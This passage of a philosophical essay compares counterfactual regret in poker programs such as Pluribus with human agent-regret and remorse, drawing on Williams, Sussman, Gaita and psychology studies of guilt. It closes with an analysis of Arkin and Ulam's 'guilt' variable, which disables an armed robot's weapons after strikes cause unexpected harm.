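Pluribus, which Carnegie Mellon and Facebook announced in 2019, played six-player no-limit hold'em. It too built a blueprint by playing against copies of itself, and improved on it by searching during the hand. *Stochastic Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games* explains that the full game was too large to go through even a moderate number of times, so both programs computed their blueprints with versions of CFR that sample parts of the game.

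Carnegie Mellon University describes two experiments with Pluribus. In one, the professionals Darren Elias and Chris Ferguson each played 5,000 hands against five copies of the program. In the other, one copy played 10,000 hands against five professionals at a time, drawn from a group of 13. The second experiment took 12 days, and Pluribus won 48 thousandths of a big blind per hand, according to Discover's *An AI Bot Just Beat Poker Pros In Six-Player Texas Hold’em*. The standard error was 25 thousandths, so the result was less decisive than the one for Libratus.

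In *Superhuman AI for multiplayer poker*, Brown and Sandholm acknowledge that games with more than two players raise fundamental problems of their own. The equilibrium guarantee does not cover these games, and the case for Pluribus rests on its results against people.

### What newer versions have added

Recent work has mostly made CFR faster. *Parallelizing Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (Kim and Sandholm, 2026) rewrites it as a series of matrix operations, which graphics processors handle well. The resulting program runs up to 10,000 times faster than the versions in OpenSpiel, Google DeepMind's game-playing library, which run on an ordinary processor. *Real-Time Parallel Counterfactual Regret Minimization* (2026) compares a new program with an established one, PokerRL. When both had the same computing time, a perfect opponent could win only about a seventh as much from the new program's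 strategy as from PokerRL's. That test used a small piece of the last betting round, with 93 points in the game tree, and the researchers turned off the new program's features that PokerRL lacks.

Other researchers have changed how the program handles negative regrets. Under ordinary regret matching, an action with a total of −500 must make up that 500 before the program will try it again. *Last-Iterate Convergence in Adaptive Regret Minimization for Approximate Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium* (2025) gives the formula for the version that cuts negative totals to zero, so the program can try an action again as soon as it starts to do well. As its title suggests, the paper's own aim is a method whose latest strategy approaches equilibrium, which would make the averaging unnecessary.

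"Predictive" versions also guess the next round's regrets, usually by assuming they will resemble the last round's, so the program responds to a regret before incurring it. This can speed up CFR considerably in practice, but *IR-PRM+ with Previous-Utility Prediction* (2026) notes that the basic predictive method can be unstable and that some remedies need careful tuning. The paper proposes a variant that it claims has constant regret, meaning that the total stays below a fixed limit however long the game goes on.

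In *Discovering Multiagent Learning Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026), a language model searches for new variants by rewriting three pieces of the code. The first adds new regrets to the old totals and may shrink or cap them, the second turns the totals into a mix of actions, and the third averages the mixes.

Programs can also master games with hidden information without storing regrets. A program called Ataraxos beat Pim Niemeijer, the most successful player in the history of Stratego, a war board game in which each side's pieces are hidden from the other. It won 15 games, lost one and drew four, according to Infobae's *Una IA le ganó al mejor jugador de Stratego de la historia* (2026). It learned by playing against itself, using reinforcement learning, and used a second network to estimate the identity of each opposing piece. Gabriele Farina, one of its developers, said that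 the techniques developed for games like poker could not scale to Stratego. He also said that a person may be alarmed when a valuable piece is exposed, while the program can stay surprisingly serene. This describes its play fairly, although the program did not have any alarm to overcome.

### What the regrets are about

CFR's regrets have something in common with human regret. They compare what the program did with what it could have done, they persist, and they change what it does next. Zeelenberg called human regret functional because it may help people learn from their mistakes, and CFR's totals serve that function extremely well. If a gambler's regret over a bad fold has a counterpart in any machine, CFR's regrets are a good candidate, though a gambler who regrets a fold does not usually think that he has wronged anyone.

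A poker program's regrets give little reason to think it has wronged anyone, because most of them concern hands that it never played against anybody. In two billion rounds of self-play, its opponent was another set of totals in the same computer. In Kuhn poker, the program could update the regrets for the second player's queen without dealing her that card, because the update used the probability of that deal. CFR can also build up large regrets at a decision point that its own strategy never reaches. The officer who approved the drone strike, however, has two actual deaths to answer for. If she had never approved a strike, she would have wronged nobody in that street.

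The regrets can also be negative, as they were after the win with paper. A negative regret means that the alternative would have been worse, and it offsets positive regrets from other rounds. This makes sense for measuring an action's average performance, but later good decisions don't offset a wrongful killing in this way. Researchers also reset or shrink CFR's totals because tests show that this helps it reach a better strategy sooner, and nobody has reason to object. An officer couldn't reset or shrink her remorse for that reason.

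The regret totals can also all be deleted after training, because the program can play from the average strategy that training produces. Libratus and Pluribus did run new calculations during their matches, but these were to work out how best to play the rest of the hand. By contrast, if a general deleted the record of a wrongful strike after its lessons had been added to the manual, the victims' families would still have a complaint against him.

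The clearest difference between this kind of regret and remorse concerns the opponent. In a zero-sum game, the opponent's loss is the player's gain, so your regret grows with the amount you could have taken from him and didn't. Your regret of 2 for not having shown scissors is the difference between losing a dollar and taking one from him. It would still be 2 if he had been desperate for the money. Remorse over what you had done to him would push you in the other direction, towards giving something back.

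Even the human opponents had no complaint. The professionals had agreed to play a game that allows bluffing, and the Pluribus team paid those in the 10,000-hand experiment at least 40 cents a hand. If Libratus had cheated by reading its opponents' cards, they would have had a serious grievance, but its regrets would have shown only which actions earned more chips with the extra information.

### The Pentagon contract

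Tuomas Sandholm, who developed Libratus and Pluribus with Noam Brown, founded Strategy Robot in early 2018 to apply the technology behind Libratus to wargames and military simulations. That August, the Defense Innovation Unit, a Pentagon office that looks for useful commercial technology, awarded the company a $10 million contract, according to Monch's *Poker Robot Implementing Defense Innovation Unit Programme*. nextpit's *Libratus, the poker playing AI bot, has been drafted* instead describes the contract as being with the US Army and "in support of" the unit. The contract became widely known in 2019.

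Both reports are about software for simulation, strategy and planning, and neither supports the claim that any weapon runs on counterfactual regret. Sandholm still listed Strategy Robot among his affiliations in his 2026 paper with Kim, but that doesn't show what the company now does for the military.

A planning tool can still affect who gets killed, so it matters how its designers set up the game. Suppose they modelled the hunt for the truck as a zero-sum game between the army and the enemy. The two passersby would not be players, so their deaths would count only if somebody included them in the payoffs. If the designers entered the deaths as a loss to the army, the zero-sum assumption would make them an equal gain for the enemy. That might be accurate for an enemy who hopes to benefit from civilian deaths, but it would be wrong for one who also wants to avoid them. The designers could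 drop the assumption, but they would lose the guarantee that the average strategies approach a Nash equilibrium.

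## A driver who kills a child: agent-regret and remorse

A lorry driver is sober, alert and within the speed limit, and he has maintained his brakes. A child runs out in front of him, and he hits and kills her. Bernard Williams introduced this driver in his 1976 essay "Moral Luck" to describe a feeling that he thought most moral philosophy left out. The driver did nothing wrong, so remorse seems out of place, but it would be odd if he felt only what a stranger feels on reading about the accident.

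Williams called the driver's feeling agent-regret. For him, ordinary regret was the thought that things would have been much better otherwise, together with a wish that they had been. As Sussman explains in *Is Agent-Regret Rational?* (2014), people can feel this regret about things nobody did, such as a hot summer or the shortness of human life. A passenger in the cab may be as horrified as the driver and wish just as strongly that the child had lived. The driver has the further thought that he killed her, which moves him to apologise, seek forgiveness and do something for her parents. If the passenger asked the parents to forgive him, they wouldn't know what he meant, unless he thought he could have shouted a warning.

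Friends will try to comfort the driver by telling him that he couldn't have stopped in time, which would bring him closer to the passenger's point of view. Williams thought they would be right to do this, but that people would have doubts about a driver who reached that view too easily. Suppose the police tell the driver that he was not at fault, and he replies that he can still make his afternoon delivery. He has understood the facts, and his feelings fit them. Sussman finds it strange that something seems morally wrong with this man, while a more confused driver would strike us as the better person.

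Williams denied that the more troubled driver had to be confused. In a passage Sussman quotes, he called it "a kind of insanity" never to have such feelings towards anyone. He thought that people cannot entirely detach themselves from what they did unintentionally and still keep their identity and character as agents. The child's death will always be something the driver did, while the passenger will remember it as something terrible he saw.

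### Why insurance may not be enough

The driver might simply think it unfair for the parents to bear the whole loss. Sussman points out that a common insurance fund would then do better than the driver, because it would spread the cost over more people. Williams thought no such fund could take the driver's place. Sussman compares the driver with a teacher who has insulted a student. A statement from the head of the department would not satisfy the teacher's own need to apologise.

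The legal rule of strict liability comes closer. Under it, people pay for harm they caused even if they weren't at fault. The driver chose to take a heavy vehicle onto the road and benefits when nothing goes wrong, so it seems fair that he should bear most of the cost when something does. This could justify raising his insurance premiums, but it doesn't explain why he would feel he had to knock on the parents' door, or why they might care whether he did.

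Often the driver can do nothing that would count as repair. Williams recognised that in such cases only the desire to make reparation remains, along with the painful knowledge that it is useless, and that a person may express this desire through some other action. The driver might, for example, spend his weekends campaigning for a crossing outside the school. *Agent-regret, accidents, and respect* argues that others should find ways to respond to people like him without blaming them. It draws on tort law, which deals with compensation for injuries, and on restorative justice, in which those who caused a harm can meet those who suffered it.

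### Whether the blameless driver is being irrational

It would be odd if the driver should blame himself but nobody else who knows the same facts should blame him. One could conclude that agent-regret is a confused mix of ordinary regret and remorse. Sussman shows how someone who holds this view could still explain why we are suspicious of the cheerful driver.

The driver has a strong interest in believing himself innocent, and most people know that they are biased in their own favour. A decent driver would therefore take seriously the possibility that he was at fault until somebody less biased had cleared him. Withholding an apology he owes the parents would also be worse than offering one he doesn't owe, because the first is an injustice to them and the second is usually a kindness. The parents may well blame him in the first days, and it would be cruel to argue with them, so he has good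 reason to accept the blame for a while. This fits Williams's observation that the driver should start from agent-regret and work through it over time. Even if the feeling is irrational, it could be a good sign, because a driver without it would more likely be complacent than exceptionally clear-headed.

The argument from self-doubt is much weaker if a dashboard camera clears the driver within the hour. He then has little reason to doubt his innocence, yet few people would think he should go straight back to his deliveries. The argument about the parents still applies, but it gives him a reason to accept their blame, which he could do without feeling anything.

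Susan Wolf offers a more sympathetic account in "The Moral of Moral Luck". She thinks the driver shows a virtue that has no name, which consists in accepting that our actions affect others in ways we neither intend nor foresee, and that he need not reproach himself. Sussman objects that Wolf leaves out what makes the feeling distinctive. The driver's sister may also wish fervently that somebody else had been driving, but she doesn't feel she has to make amends.

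Sussman's own explanation starts with the seconds before the collision. The lorry threatened the child's life, so she would have been entitled to stop it by force (Sussman imagines her with a rocket launcher), even if that injured the innocent driver. For those seconds, bad luck had made enemies of people who had done each other no wrong. Afterwards, they need a way to acknowledge together that they were enemies and no longer are. No ritual exists for this, so the driver borrows the form of an apology. He asks for forgiveness, and the parents should tell him that there is nothing to forgive. His apology need not include a promise to drive differently, because he drove as well as anyone could ask.

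This explains why the driver has to go in person and the insurance fund could not take his place. It accounts less convincingly for what he feels when he lies awake, since he is probably thinking about the child rather than his standing with her family. But both Williams and Sussman describe a response that cannot be a matter of correcting an error, because the driver made none.

### A careless driver and a murderer

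Now suppose the driver noticed a week earlier that his brakes were soft, and put off the repair to avoid missing a bonus. The child runs out at the same place, and the driver could have stopped if his brakes had been sound. Both drivers have the same mathematical regret relative to taking a different road that morning, but the second one wronged the child. He did not intend to harm her, or even to be careless. Sussman thinks remorse is still rational here, because the driver should have known better.

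Remorse also differs from the judgement that a wrong took place. The parents' lawyer may conclude that the driver owes them a confession and an apology, and she may feel strongly about it, but only he can decide to confess and apologise. According to Sussman, when the driver reaches the same conclusion in remorse, he accepts the obligation and begins to act on it. If he agreed with the lawyer but had no inclination to act, we would doubt that he felt remorse.

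In a worse version, the driver steers at the child to take revenge on her father. Years later, he may regret it because he is in prison, or because revenge brought him no satisfaction. He may even be ashamed of having broken his own rule never to hurt children. These feelings need not be remorse as the philosopher Raimond Gaita understands it. In *Good and Evil*, he puts remorse at the centre of moral life. *Minstrel Shows and Murderous Tautologies* (Backström, 2026) quotes Gaita's description of remorse as "a recognition of the reality of another through the shock of wronging her". Gaita compares it with grief, in which we recognise somebody's reality through the shock of losing her.

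Gaita thinks moral philosophers tend to lose sight of the victim by treating her as an instance of something else, such as a principle or a value. He says the result is parody. A murderer would sound ridiculous if he sobbed that he had violated a rule all rational people would accept, even if the rule were a good one. His wrong was to kill this girl, and in remorse he remembers her.

Gaita thinks remorse is impartial in another way. Wronging a person whom society counts as a nobody is, in his view, as terrible as wronging somebody important, so in that sense the victim could have been anyone. But the person who feels remorse thinks of the victim as a particular person, not as an anonymous member of a class. Gaita writes that remorse keeps our victims with us "in all their individuality". He also thinks we can see their preciousness only in the light of love. He means partly that we would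 have no sense of people as sacred, or as having inalienable rights, if humans did not love one another in the many ways they do.

Gaita thinks that white slaveowners in the American South saw slaves as less than fully human. They found it unintelligible that they could wrong a slave in the way they could wrong a white person, so they could not feel remorse for what they did to slaves. Backström argues instead that wrongdoers generally know their victims are fully human, and that they deny or excuse what they did to protect themselves from remorse. Slaveowners prohibited slaves from learning to read, for example, which they would have had no reason to do with a horse. If Backström is right, people who show no remorse may be deceiving themselves, whereas on Gaita's account they may have no remorse to suppress.

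A driver can also kill someone knowingly without doing wrong. Suppose his brakes fail without warning, and he steers away from five people and hits one. Sussman thinks that somebody who does the right thing in such a dilemma has no reason for remorse, but shouldn't feel as he would about brushing his teeth either. His example is a doctor who rightly neglects one patient in order to treat several others. She may owe that patient an explanation, a willingness to hear him out if he protests, and extra help in future. Amélie Rorty's essay "Agent Regret" (1980) also uses the term broadly, so that a person may feel agent-regret about something she did and would do again. She can find the action painful to remember without judging that it was wrong.

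### Five conditions for remorse

Together, these cases suggest five conditions for remorse:

1. It concerns a particular past act of one's own. (Failing to do something, such as having the brakes repaired, also counts.)
2. The person sees that act as a wrong done to someone.
3. It does not lapse once the person has learned the lesson.
4. It moves the person to admit the wrong and repair it, even at a cost.
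5. It hurts.

The passenger's regret fails the first condition, and the blameless driver's agent-regret fails the second, although it may meet the others. The murderer's regret about his prison sentence also fails the second, because he is thinking only about what the killing did to him.

The careless driver shows the third condition most clearly. He replaces his brakes the next morning and checks them every day for the rest of his career, so he has learned all he can about brakes from the accident. If his remorse ended there, he would have treated the girl's death only as information about his brakes. The condition doesn't require remorse to last forever. It may ease when her parents forgive him or when he has done what he can for them, but these events change his relation to them and have little to do with how safely he now drives.

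The fourth condition matters most when nobody else knows about the brakes. The police assume that the collision damaged them, and the coroner is about to record an accident. The driver can stay silent and keep his licence, or he can tell the truth and perhaps go to prison. Silence doesn't prove that he feels no remorse, since people who feel real remorse sometimes lose their nerve, but to count as remorseful he must at least feel drawn to tell the truth.

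Philosophers disagree about several of these conditions. David Enoch, whose view Sussman discusses, considers parents who take responsibility for what their children did and citizens who take responsibility for their country's crimes. He also thinks something like an apology can be due without self-reproach. Sussman replies that such people feel something closer to shame, combined with a willingness to act as guarantor for someone else. Philosophers also think people can regret a much wider range of things than they can feel remorse for. *An encompassing account of regret* (2025) argues that regret can be fitting for more than the past or our own actions.

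The second condition conflicts with ordinary English, in which people speak of "buyer's remorse" about an expensive sofa. Sussman accepts this usage because the buyer reproaches himself for a bad choice, but Gaita's definition excludes it because the buyer has wronged nobody. The narrower meaning is more useful for the driver's case because it distinguishes remorse over the child's death from any regret he might have about buying a lorry with such poor brakes.

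Sussman notes that accounts of agent-regret, including those of Wolf, R. Jay Wallace and Joseph Raz, often leave out the urge to repair, because it is hard to make sense of when nobody is at fault. The careless driver's urge does make sense, because he owes something. But the person he wronged is dead, so he can make amends only to others, and he may think this is not the same.

### Two sceptics and the uses of guilt

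In his *Ethics* (1677), Spinoza denied that repentance is a virtue or that it comes from reason. He thought that anyone who repents is wretched twice over, first because a bad desire overcame him and then because he is sad about it. He defined repentance as sadness accompanied by the idea of something we believe we did by a free decision, and he thought free decisions were an illusion. He still saw a use for repentance, because most people do not live by reason and he thought it better that they feel humility, repentance and fear than none of these.

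In *Is It Reasonable to Regret Things One Did?*, Bittner (1992) takes up the complaint that regret only adds a second misery to the first. The careless driver has already done something terrible, and his suffering doesn't bring the child back. He doesn't need to suffer in order to confess, compensate the parents and drive more carefully. If he does all this promptly and generously, and sleeps well every night, Spinoza and Bittner can ask what good it would do anyone if he slept badly.

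The parents may feel that such a man has not understood what he did to their daughter. Gaita would agree, because he describes remorse as a *pained* recognition, and his comparison with grief helps explain why. A widower who arranges an excellent funeral and feels no sorrow may know every fact about his wife's death, but we would wonder what she had meant to him. A sceptic could reply that although pain and understanding usually go together in human beings, we have no proof that understanding requires pain. The parents' reaction doesn't refute that reply. Still, they have a reason to want more than good conduct from him, because a person can confess and pay compensation just to be done with the matter.

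Spinoza and Bittner do not dispute the five conditions as a description of the feeling. They agree that it hurts, and object to it for that reason. They disagree with Gaita about whether a reasonable person would want to have it.

A modern view similar to Spinoza's concession is the functional one, which holds that people have a capacity for guilt because it corrects their conduct and repairs their relationships. An angry victim may walk away for good, but if the offender feels bad, apologises and behaves better, the two may go on cooperating. If guilt protects relationships, people should feel more of it towards those they expect to need. *Examining the role of relational utility in guilt and regret* (Zhang, Zeelenberg and Breugelmans, 2024) describes an earlier study by Nelissen in which people felt guiltier about hurting someone who was useful for their future goals than about hurting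 someone who was not.

Nelissen's result is hard to reconcile with Gaita's claim that wronging a nobody is as terrible as wronging somebody important. But Gaita's claim is about remorse in which the wrongdoer sees the victim truthfully, and he thinks remorse has many corrupt forms. Nelissen's result may show how often guilt falls short of that standard. The functional view could also be right about why people have guilt without explaining what a guilty person is thinking about. Parents' love for their children presumably exists because it kept children alive, but a mother sitting by her son's hospital bed is thinking about him, not the survival of her genes.

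The third condition is harder for the functional view to explain, since pain that continues after the driver has changed his behavior and compensated the family seems to serve no purpose. A defender could answer that a person who could switch off his guilt by deciding that he had learned his lesson would be tempted to do so too early, so guilt that lasts longer than necessary might work better than guilt he could end at will. That is a plausible reason why evolution or upbringing might have made guilt persistent, but the driver himself doesn't keep thinking about the child in order to guard against his own excuses.

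### Regret when somebody else gets hurt

Psychologists have tested whether regret and guilt are different feelings or different names for the same feeling. Berndsen and colleagues, in *Guilt and regret* (2004), concluded that guilt results from harm to others and regret from harm to oneself. Zeelenberg and Breugelmans, in *The Role of Interpersonal Harm in Distinguishing Regret From Guilt* (2008), doubted the claim about regret. They pointed out that the earlier scenarios had differed in other ways, such as the kind of harm, and ran three studies of their own.

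In the first study, 50 people on a university campus imagined leaving their shoes on the bathroom floor. Half read that they tripped over the shoes at night and broke a foot, and the other half read that their mother did. They rated their feelings from 0 to 10. Guilt averaged 7.8 when the mother was hurt and 5.3 when they were hurt themselves. Regret averaged 7.2 and 6.3 respectively, a difference small enough to be due to chance. The second study asked 64 people to imagine leaving a bicycle unlocked and having it stolen. The wish to apologise averaged 4.6 out of 5 if the bicycle was their mother's and 2.0 if it was their own, while regret and the wish to undo what had happened hardly differed between the two cases.

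The third study used real memories. The researchers asked 96 students to describe an occasion when they had felt regret or one when they had felt guilt, with 48 in each group. Harm to somebody else was the main subject of 42 of the guilt stories, which included damage to a parent's car. It was also the main subject of 30 of the regret stories, such as one about reading someone's private letters. The students then rated what they had thought, felt and wanted at the time. Only six guilt stories were mainly about harm to oneself, too few to analyse, but the other three groups can be compared:

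| Average rating, from 0 to 5 | Regret, harm to oneself | Regret, harm to another | Guilt, harm to another |
|---|---|---|---|
| I missed an opportunity | 3.9 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| I did damage to another | 0.8 | 4.2 | 3.9 |
| I violated a moral norm | 1.3 | 3.2 | 2.9 |
| I wanted to apologise to someone | 1.2 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| I wanted to be forgiven | 1.8 | 3.5 | 3.7 |
| I wanted to undo what had happened | 3.6 | 3.9 | 3.2 |

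Regret about harm to another person closely resembled guilt. Across all 20 thoughts, feelings and wishes, the rank correlation between the two was 0.92, where 1 would mean an identical order. The correlation between regret about harm to another and regret about harm to oneself was only 0.20. People who say they regret something may therefore mean an experience much like remorse or one much like a gambler's annoyance with himself, and we have to ask who was harmed to find out which.

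Zeelenberg and Breugelmans warn that regret and guilt are not always the same emotion, even when somebody else was harmed, because their questions did not cover everything that might distinguish the two. They asked about guilt but not about remorse by name. The wishes to apologise and be forgiven come close to the fourth condition, but a single questionnaire could not test the third, which concerns what happens to the feeling after the lesson has been learned. The participants were mostly young, and none of the scenarios or examples in the paper was anything like killing a child.

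In two later studies, published as *The role of self-discrepancies in distinguishing regret from guilt*, Zhang, Zeelenberg and colleagues looked for another way to separate the two emotions. The 1,998 Chinese and American participants felt more regret about falling short of the person they would like to be than about falling short of the person they ought to be. A driver may regret that he never became a surgeon, for example, without thinking he owed it to anybody.

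### Regret in men with psychopathic traits

If regret and remorse are different, some people might feel one and not the other. People with psychopathy seem a good group to examine, because *Cognitive neuroscience of human counterfactual reasoning* lists a lack of genuine remorse among the traits that distinguish psychopathy from other antisocial syndromes.

Baskin-Sommers, Stuppy-Sullivan and Buckholtz (2016), in *Psychopathic individuals exhibit but do not avoid regret during counterfactual decision making*, tested men with a gambling game. The sample was 62 men aged 18 to 55, according to IBTimes UK's *Psychopaths feel regret, they just can't use it to adapt their behaviour*. On each turn, a man chose between two wheels, with results ranging from losing 210 points to winning 210. He then saw his result and what the other wheel would have given him, and rated how he felt, from very disappointed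 to very pleased.

Men with high psychopathy scores felt at least as bad as the others when they learned that the wheel they hadn't chosen would have paid more. But they used the available information less to avoid that feeling. Baskin-Sommers told Vice that most people should choose the less risky wheel in such a situation, whereas these men tended to choose the riskier one. Joshua Buckholtz described this as "a blindness to future regret" in Harvard Gazette's *A revised portrait of psychopaths* (2017).

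Baskin-Sommers and colleagues report that the men whose choices were less sensitive to future regret had been in prison more often. According to Buckholtz, how bad the men felt after a disappointing result did not predict how often they had been in prison. So a person can suffer from regret without using it to guide later choices, which is its supposed function. This is a problem for any argument that somebody must be learning from his mistakes because he is obviously upset about them.

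The study doesn't show whether these men felt remorse. They lost only points in a game, which harmed nobody else, so the second condition could not apply. Baskin-Sommers told the journalist Eric Dolan that remorse is related to regret and that the study did not examine it (*Yale scientist*, 2017). Vice nevertheless wrote that people who think they made the wrong choice "feel regret or remorse", as if the two words were interchangeable.

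The evidence that psychopaths feel regret has other limits. Quartz's *Psychopaths actually do feel regret, new research finds* notes that nobody had formally diagnosed the men as psychopaths, and that their scores came from a questionnaire, the Self-Report Psychopathy–III scale. Hughes, Dolan and Stout, in *Regret in the context of unobtained rewards in criminal offenders*, also used a simulated gambling task and found that 60 imprisoned offenders felt less regret than 20 people outside prison. They compared prisoners with other people, so their finding doesn't directly contradict a result about psychopathy scores, but it leaves open how much regret people who have committed serious crimes still feel.

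Evidence about guilt requires a task in which somebody else can lose out. *Psychopathic traits are related to diminished guilt aversion and reduced trustworthiness* used a trust game, in which one player hands over money and the other decides how much to return. The researchers asked the second players how guilty they would have felt if they had returned less. On one personality questionnaire, those with more psychopathic traits said they would have felt less guilt, with a correlation of −0.33. Those who scored higher on one part of it also returned less money. But on a Self-Report Psychopathy scale, the kind of measure used with the wheels, the correlation with guilt was only −0.09, which could easily be chance. So it is unclear whether the men who minded choosing the wrong wheel would have minded cheating a partner less than other people would.

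## The military robot with a guilt variable

*An ethical adaptor* (Arkin and Ulam, 2009) describes software that gives an armed robot a running number called "guilt". The number rises when a strike does more damage than the robot predicted, and as it rises, the software switches off the robot's weapons. Ronald Arkin is a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and the US Army Research Office funded the work. He and his colleagues tested the software only in simulation. *Moral Decision-making in Autonomous Systems*, by Arkin, Ulam and Wagner, later gave a fuller account, with the equations and a worked example.

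Arkin and Ulam deliberately took the word "guilt" from psychology, while poker researchers inherited "regret" from statistics. According to the Moral Machines blog post *Guilty robots make it into NYT* (2009), which quotes the New York Times, Arkin had also considered remorse, compassion and shame. Arkin and colleagues explain that an agent that feels guilt condemns a particular act, whereas one that feels shame condemns itself, so guilt gives the agent a chance to do better.

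Arkin's final report to the Army, *An Ethical Basis for Autonomous System Deployment* (2009), described the wider project as generating an artificial "conscience" (his quotation marks). The project also surveyed soldiers, policymakers, roboticists and members of the public. Among respondents, 49% thought guilt would be beneficial in a military robot, 59% thought sympathy would be, and 75% opposed anger. They blamed robots less than any other party for lethal errors, but 40% still considered an autonomous robot significantly responsible for its errors.

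### Vetting a strike before the robot fires

Arkin's research started from the hypothesis that autonomous weapons could eventually behave more humanely than human soldiers. A frightened soldier may shoot a civilian and plead self-defence, for example, but a robot has no need to protect itself.

The main safeguard in his design is the "ethical governor", named after the device that James Watt used to keep steam engines within safe limits. It sits between the software that proposes actions and the weapons themselves. In the tests, the proposing software tries to fire at every enemy target it identifies, and the governor puts each proposal through four checks:

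1. Has the robot identified the target with enough certainty?
2. Would the strike break any prohibition in the laws of war or the rules of engagement? (The rules of engagement are a force's own orders about when it may fire.)
3. Do the rules of engagement require the robot to fire? Permission alone is not enough.
4. Can the robot destroy the target without causing harm out of proportion to the target's military importance? To find out, the governor searches through the available weapons, firing patterns and release points for a combination that is likely to succeed with as little collateral damage as possible.

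If a proposal fails any of these checks, the robot doesn't fire. The last check draws on what the philosopher Michael Walzer calls double intention. Under the older principle of double effect, a soldier may accept civilian deaths that he foresees but doesn't intend, provided they are not disproportionate. Walzer adds that the soldier must also try to reduce them.

In one simulated mission, loosely based on a real event, a drone finds a group of enemy soldiers attending a funeral in a zone where it may fire. The governor blocks the strike because the cemetery counts as a cultural landmark, and one of the prohibitions covers any target close to such a landmark. It reports this reason to the human commander. This prohibition would not have stopped the drone if the funeral had been in an open field.

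The design assumes that a robot can reliably tell soldiers from civilians. Arkin and colleagues acknowledge that the technology of the time could not do this in most situations, although they expected machines to eventually do it better than people. The fourth check also depends on a prediction of how much collateral damage each option would cause. If that prediction is wrong, a strike can pass every check and still kill people it was not predicted to harm.

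### How the adaptor works

The "ethical adaptor" deals with such strikes afterwards. It works in six steps:

1. After firing, the robot estimates the damage from its own sensors, reports from commanders on the ground and any other intelligence. It looks at civilian casualties, casualties on its own side and damage to civilian buildings.
2. It compares this estimate with the governor's prediction. If *d* is the observed damage of one type, *d̂* the predicted damage and *t* a tolerance, guilt is due when *d* − *d̂* > *t*. A designer who wants the robot to react to any unexpected civilian casualty sets that tolerance to zero.
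3. It calculates an amount of guilt.
4. It adds this amount to the running total, which cannot fall during the mission unless an operator intervenes.
5. It compares the total with a threshold for each class of weapon and disables every class whose threshold the total has passed. The most destructive weapons have the lowest thresholds, so the robot loses them first.
6. If the total reaches a maximum, it disables all the weapons until people have reviewed the mission. The robot can stay in the field as a scout.

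Criticism from operators or other friendly personnel can also raise the total. This is self-review in the broad sense.

The amount in the third step comes from the formula

Guilt = *a*(β − θ).

Here β measures how serious the situation is, and θ is a threshold that somebody sets for each robot before the mission. The scaling factor *a* lies between 0 and 1, and it gets smaller as the mission becomes more important. To find β, the adaptor multiplies four kinds of harm by their weights, adds the results together, and then adds a further term, τ, which comes from the operator's input. The example uses these weights:

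| Kind of harm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Casualties on the robot's own side | ∞ |
| Civilian casualties | 1 |
| Civilian casualties beyond what the target's importance allows | 50 |
| Damage to civilian buildings beyond what the target's importance allows | 25 |

The formula comes from a model that the psychologists Smits and De Boeck published in 2003. Their model gives the probability that a person feels guilty in a given situation. In their version, *a*(β − θ) equals the natural logarithm of the odds of feeling guilty. If the situation's power to induce guilt (β) equals the person's threshold (θ), the probability is 50%. If *a* is 1 and β exceeds θ by 2, the probability is 88%.

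Arkin and colleagues kept *a*(β − θ) but used it as an amount of guilt. They also changed *a* from a weight for the situation to a discount for military importance. Even in its original form, the equation described guilt from the outside. A psychologist could use it to predict, without feeling anything herself, that a student who damages his mother's car will probably feel guilty.

### Two deaths and a damaged building

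In the worked example, an unmanned helicopter patrols between two zones where it may attack enemy soldiers. It carries guided bombs, Hellfire missiles and a chain gun. The mission is of medium importance, so *a* is 0.75, and the maximum level of guilt is 100.

In the first zone, the helicopter bombs an enemy unit after predicting no civilian deaths and no excessive damage to buildings. Ground forces then discover that the bomb killed two civilians, and the helicopter detects that a nearby civilian building is badly damaged. The adaptor calculates

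0.75 × [(0 × ∞) + (2 × 1) + (1 × 50) + (1 × 25)] = 0.75 × 77 = 57.75.

The calculation leaves out θ and τ, which amounts to setting both to zero. It also multiplies zero by infinity. That product is undefined in ordinary arithmetic, but it is clearly meant to show that guilt does not increase when there are no friendly casualties.

The 1 in front of the 50 is harder to interpret. It is defined as the number of civilian casualties beyond what the target's importance allows. Two people died, but the researchers enter 1 because they treat the error as "an underestimate of a single magnitude". If the term counted people and the allowance was zero, the entry would be 2 and the guilt 0.75 × 127 = 95.25, nearly enough to disable every weapon after one strike.

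A guilt value of 57.75 exceeds only the threshold for the bombs. The helicopter flies on to the second zone and attacks another target with missiles. The damage again exceeds the prediction, and more civilians die. The guilt total reaches the maximum, and the adaptor disables all the weapons. The researchers don't give figures for this second strike, but an exact repeat of the first would bring the total to 115.5.

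The prototype's response is therefore quite narrow. The first strike went wrong because the damage prediction was wrong, and the adaptor took away the bombs without changing how the robot predicts damage. The helicopter then made another bad prediction with its missiles. A human pilot who had just learned his estimate was wrong would have reason to check the next one more carefully, whichever weapon he used.

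### The same deaths on a more important mission

The researchers also give values of *a* for missions of low and high importance. With those values, the same strike produces these results:

| Importance of the mission | *a* | Guilt from the strike | Total after an identical second strike |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1 | 77 | 154 |
| Medium | 0.75 | 57.75 | 115.5 |
| High | 0.5 | 38.5 | 77 |

In every row, the strike kills the same two people and damages the same building, but it produces half as much guilt on the important mission as on the unimportant one. The robot would lose all its weapons after two such strikes on a mission of low or medium importance, but only after a third strike and two more deaths on a mission of high importance. The threshold for the bombs in the example could be any number below 57.75. If it were 50, the robot on the important mission would still have its bombs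 after the first strike.

Arkin and colleagues intend this effect. They describe the adaptor at the medium setting as responding less to "excessive battlefield carnage" as the mission becomes more important. This has a basis in the laws of war, which allow more incidental harm when the target is more important. But the weights of 50 and 25 already account for this, because they apply only to harm beyond what the target's importance allows. The factor *a* then further discounts that excess harm according to the mission's importance.

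The importance of a task can sometimes be an excuse for causing harm. If an ambulance driver speeds to save a patient and hits someone, most people would blame him less than a man who did the same because he was late for a football match. But the emergency wouldn't excuse him for neglecting his brakes, since dangerous and important work gives him even more reason to maintain his equipment. In the example, nearly all the guilt comes from a faulty prediction, which is more like bad brakes than like speeding for a good cause.

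### When the robot expected the deaths

Suppose instead that the helicopter had correctly predicted the two deaths, that the governor had approved the strike because the target was important enough to justify them, and that no building suffered unexpected damage. The observed damage then equals the predicted damage, so *d* − *d̂* is zero. This does not exceed even a tolerance of zero, so the trigger adds no guilt.

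The weights lead to a different answer. Arkin and colleagues write that the term for civilian casualties does not depend on the difference between the two damage estimates. With two deaths and a weight of 1, this term alone would equal 0.75 × 2 = 1.5.

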